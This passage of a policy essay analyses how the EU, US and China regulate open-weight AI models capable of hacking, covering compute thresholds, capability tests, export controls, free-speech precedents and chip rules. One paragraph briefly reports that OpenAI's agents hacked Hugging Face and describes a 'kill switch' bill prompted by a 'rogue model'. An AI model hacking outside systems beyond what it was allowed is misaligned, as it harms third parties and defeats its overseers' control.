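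| Rule | Training operations | Other conditions | How much of the threshold the 30-billion-parameter example reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Generates text, speech, images or video | 27 times over |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | The Commission can also designate smaller models | 27% |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 2.7% |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | 2.7% |

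Even without the compute threshold, SB 53 would be poorly suited to regulating ordinary malware. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its clause on cyberattacks concerns models that act without meaningful human oversight, so it does not clearly cover a criminal who asks a model to write ransomware and then carries out the attack.

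The state laws may not last. An executive order from December 2025 directs White House advisers to seek a federal law overriding many state AI rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft from June would override such rules for three years. State laws that make companies disclose information also face free-speech challenges, with California as an early test case, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

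### What a capability test would catch

Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute because developers can calculate it before training starts and outsiders can roughly check it. The thresholds also spare small companies and universities from rules written for the largest developers. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better methods produce more capable models with the same compute, and distillation lets a small model learn from a large one without repeating the large model's training.

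Large models can also fall below the threshold for the EU's presumption. Training a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold, but the model could have hundreds of billions of parameters in total and be very good at hacking.

A capability test would measure hacking ability directly. For example, a law could require extra safeguards for any model that solved more than 85% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test. It would cover DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, and Moonshot's unreleased version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%, but not the released version, which scored 81.0%. The law would give developers a reason to limit their models' hacking skill, but also a reason to aim for scores just below the threshold.

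For a small code model, the test would have to use a copy with the safety tuning removed. It would also need a fixed standard, such as the tasks that AISI rates as suitable for an apprentice, because most small models would pass if they were only compared with the best models. Many small models might still pass easily, which would give their developers good evidence that a release was safe. The computing for the test would cost little compared with a $5 million training run.

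Capability tests have problems that compute thresholds avoid. Results depend on the testers' tools and effort, developers can train on public test questions, and nobody knows the score until the model exists. A sensible law could use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models need safeguards. The EU's threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations could determine which models to test, since it already covers most serious small models.

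### The federal exemption for open models

The US government has adopted a capability test for closed models but not for open ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of powerful models before release, and officials presented the details to leading AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the framework asks companies to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. It exempts open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia.

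Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) confirms the exemption, citing two sources. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release. Open models could still face review later if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). SmarterX, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese open models appear to be exempt too.

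Outsiders cannot check any of this against the text of the framework, which the White House had still not published by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. CAISI, the government's testing body, has assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but it published its findings on GLM-5.2 after the weights were out. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

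The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption on the grounds that federal agencies can adapt open models without depending on one supplier. It still favors encouraging developers to publish repeatable capability tests. Publishing such tests would be an improvement, but the benefits to federal agencies do not explain why the government should skip a voluntary test, since an agency that plans to rely on a model has more reason than most to want it tested.

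Government review of closed models is officially voluntary, but companies face pressure to comply. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the government restricted Anthropic's models ten days later. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials approved. A company that published its weights would avoid this review, although few companies would give away their most valuable product just to avoid it.

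### Bills in Congress

Senate negotiators have discussed giving the government formal power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

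The draft would cover only the most advanced models, so it would probably miss small code models. If it covered the strongest open models, the power it grants to act before release would suit open weights better than most of the alternatives. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

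House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that the bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The Center for American Progress described it in August as an early attempt at legislation. OpenAI could have obeyed a shutdown order because it ran the agents itself, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people run.

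By contrast, another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Export controls and the order to Anthropic

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of an export control order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known use of its kind. The Commerce Department issued it as an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

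The legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to nearly all foreigners. Export law traditionally covers the transfer of an item, such as source code. Fable 5 users send requests and get answers, but never receive the weights. The department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but under its own past guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release.

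Export law should in theory fit open models better, because someone who downloads weights receives the item itself, but the rules exempt software that its owner has already made widely available. An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have required companies to get licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it did not control open-weight models either.

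That rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these exclusions left most open development outside the rule's controls. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

The June order also worked because Anthropic controlled every copy that customers used, so one letter to the company was enough. For an open model, an order would have to reach the developer before publication, so officials would need to know about the model in time. The voluntary framework might have given them that warning, but it excludes open models.

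Just Security warns that controls before publication would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the main benefit of open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. This is a serious gap for malware, since a criminal in the country can attack a clinic as easily as a criminal abroad can.

### The chokepoints that remain

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one. A November 2026 rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The new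 rules also limit remote access to such chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

Chip controls may slow the development of the largest models and could make it harder to run one like GLM-5.3 at scale, but they can do very little about small code models. Training the 30-billion-parameter example takes about 1.9 million processor-hours, so a company with 1,000 data-centre processors could do it in 11 weeks. A user needs only a consumer graphics card to run it.

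Companies that store or run models are a better target for regulation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A government could require them to investigate suspicious accounts or remove models advertised for crime. These measures would mainly affect people who rent computing or search a popular site, and would not reach a criminal with a private copy.

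The US government has considered several ways to pressure Chinese developers through American companies. Axios reports that officials discussed letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered using its Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign companies. By mid-October it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developers over allegations that they copied American models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases and support for American competitors.

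The technology industry has lobbied hard against broader restrictions. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counts 77 signatories to an open letter supporting open weights. They include OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, but not Anthropic or Amazon.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of strong encryption software, treating it much like a weapon.

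Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion without adequate time limits or court review. The full court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court could decide again, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

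Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the court added that judges should consider what the code does when they decide how far the government can restrict it.

Supporters of open weights can argue that publishing a model is also a form of communication, because researchers study weights to find out how models work. A licence requirement would stop people from sharing weights before anyone had shown them to be harmful, and American courts are particularly suspicious of such restrictions. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Constitution protects a model's outputs and the developer's choices about training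 data and safeguards. That argument does not cover the weights, though a lawyer could try to extend it.

The counterargument is that weights are tools rather than speech. An essay in Lawfare argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. No programmer can read 30 billion numbers and understand what their author meant. Researchers do learn from weights, but that does not by itself make weights speech, since engineers also learn from taking engines apart and engines are not considered speech.

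The tool argument is the stronger one for most uses of weights, but it could weaken the government's position under export rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. Those rules cover source code but exclude object code, the version of a program that only a machine can use. If weights resemble object code closely enough to lose protection as speech, a developer could argue that giving them to a foreign colleague in California is not an export. Sending them abroad would still be an export.

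A licensing law could survive even if courts decide that weights are partly speech. The government would have to show, under the test in *Junger*, that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. Evidence of marginal risk would matter because a judge might ask how blocking one American code model helps if an equally good Chinese model remains available. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Quick decisions and access to a judge would answer two of the panel's objections in *Bernstein*, and the Senate draft already provides for court review.

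### China's rules on open models

China, where Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are based, mainly regulates AI services offered to its own public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent illegal content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they cover a developer's public chatbot there but probably not weights that foreigners download.

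Under the accompanying technical standard, a provider should have at least 500 test questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions. The listed risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, so a model could meet the standard and still write malware. The test also measures the model only with its refusals in place.

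Chinese cybersecurity law also forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks or stealing data. Rules from 2021 forbid publishing tools made specifically to exploit software flaws for harmful purposes. As in Germany, these bans are unlikely to cover a general code model, but they might cover one that someone had retrained and advertised for attacks.

None of these measures, as adopted, requires a developer to test a copy of the model with its safety tuning removed, or to get permission, before publishing weights abroad. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, they seem to have gone further than the published rules required. Chinese officials can also influence companies informally, so outsiders cannot be sure how voluntary those decisions were.

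### What one country can achieve alone

A country that blocks the release of a model gains time until somebody elsewhere publishes one as good. If *n* foreign developers each release a comparable model every *T* months, at unrelated times, the average wait for the next one is

T / (n + 1).

If three foreign developers each release a comparable model every four months, the average wait for one is a month. These figures are invented but plausible for small code models, which several companies publish regularly. For the strongest hacking models, only one foreign developer may release a comparable model every six months, and the average wait would be three months. A national restriction therefore causes the longest delay for the most dangerous models, and defenders could use that time to fix software.

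Restrictions also affect which models honest users choose. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) warns that ending open release in the United States would push users towards Chinese models. American developers would then lose influence over safety practices, and American agencies would be even less likely to test popular models before release. Sharma (2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, with companies giving away weights and selling the services around them. Those services at least give foreign governments something to regulate, since a company that wants paying customers in Europe has a reason to follow European rules.

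A ban on Chinese models would be weak against crime, because someone willing to write ransomware would also be willing to use a banned model. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of all models, whatever their origin. Testing would be fairer to developers than a ban and more useful to businesses choosing a model. A Chinese company could still refuse the test and publish its model, but hosts and cloud companies could then decline to offer it.

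An agreement between the United States and China to test the strongest open models before release would do more, because companies in those two countries publish most of them. Extending it to small code models would be much harder, because training one costs between $5 million and $6 million by the earlier estimate. Companies in dozens of countries can afford that, and a single country outside the agreement could supply these models to everyone.
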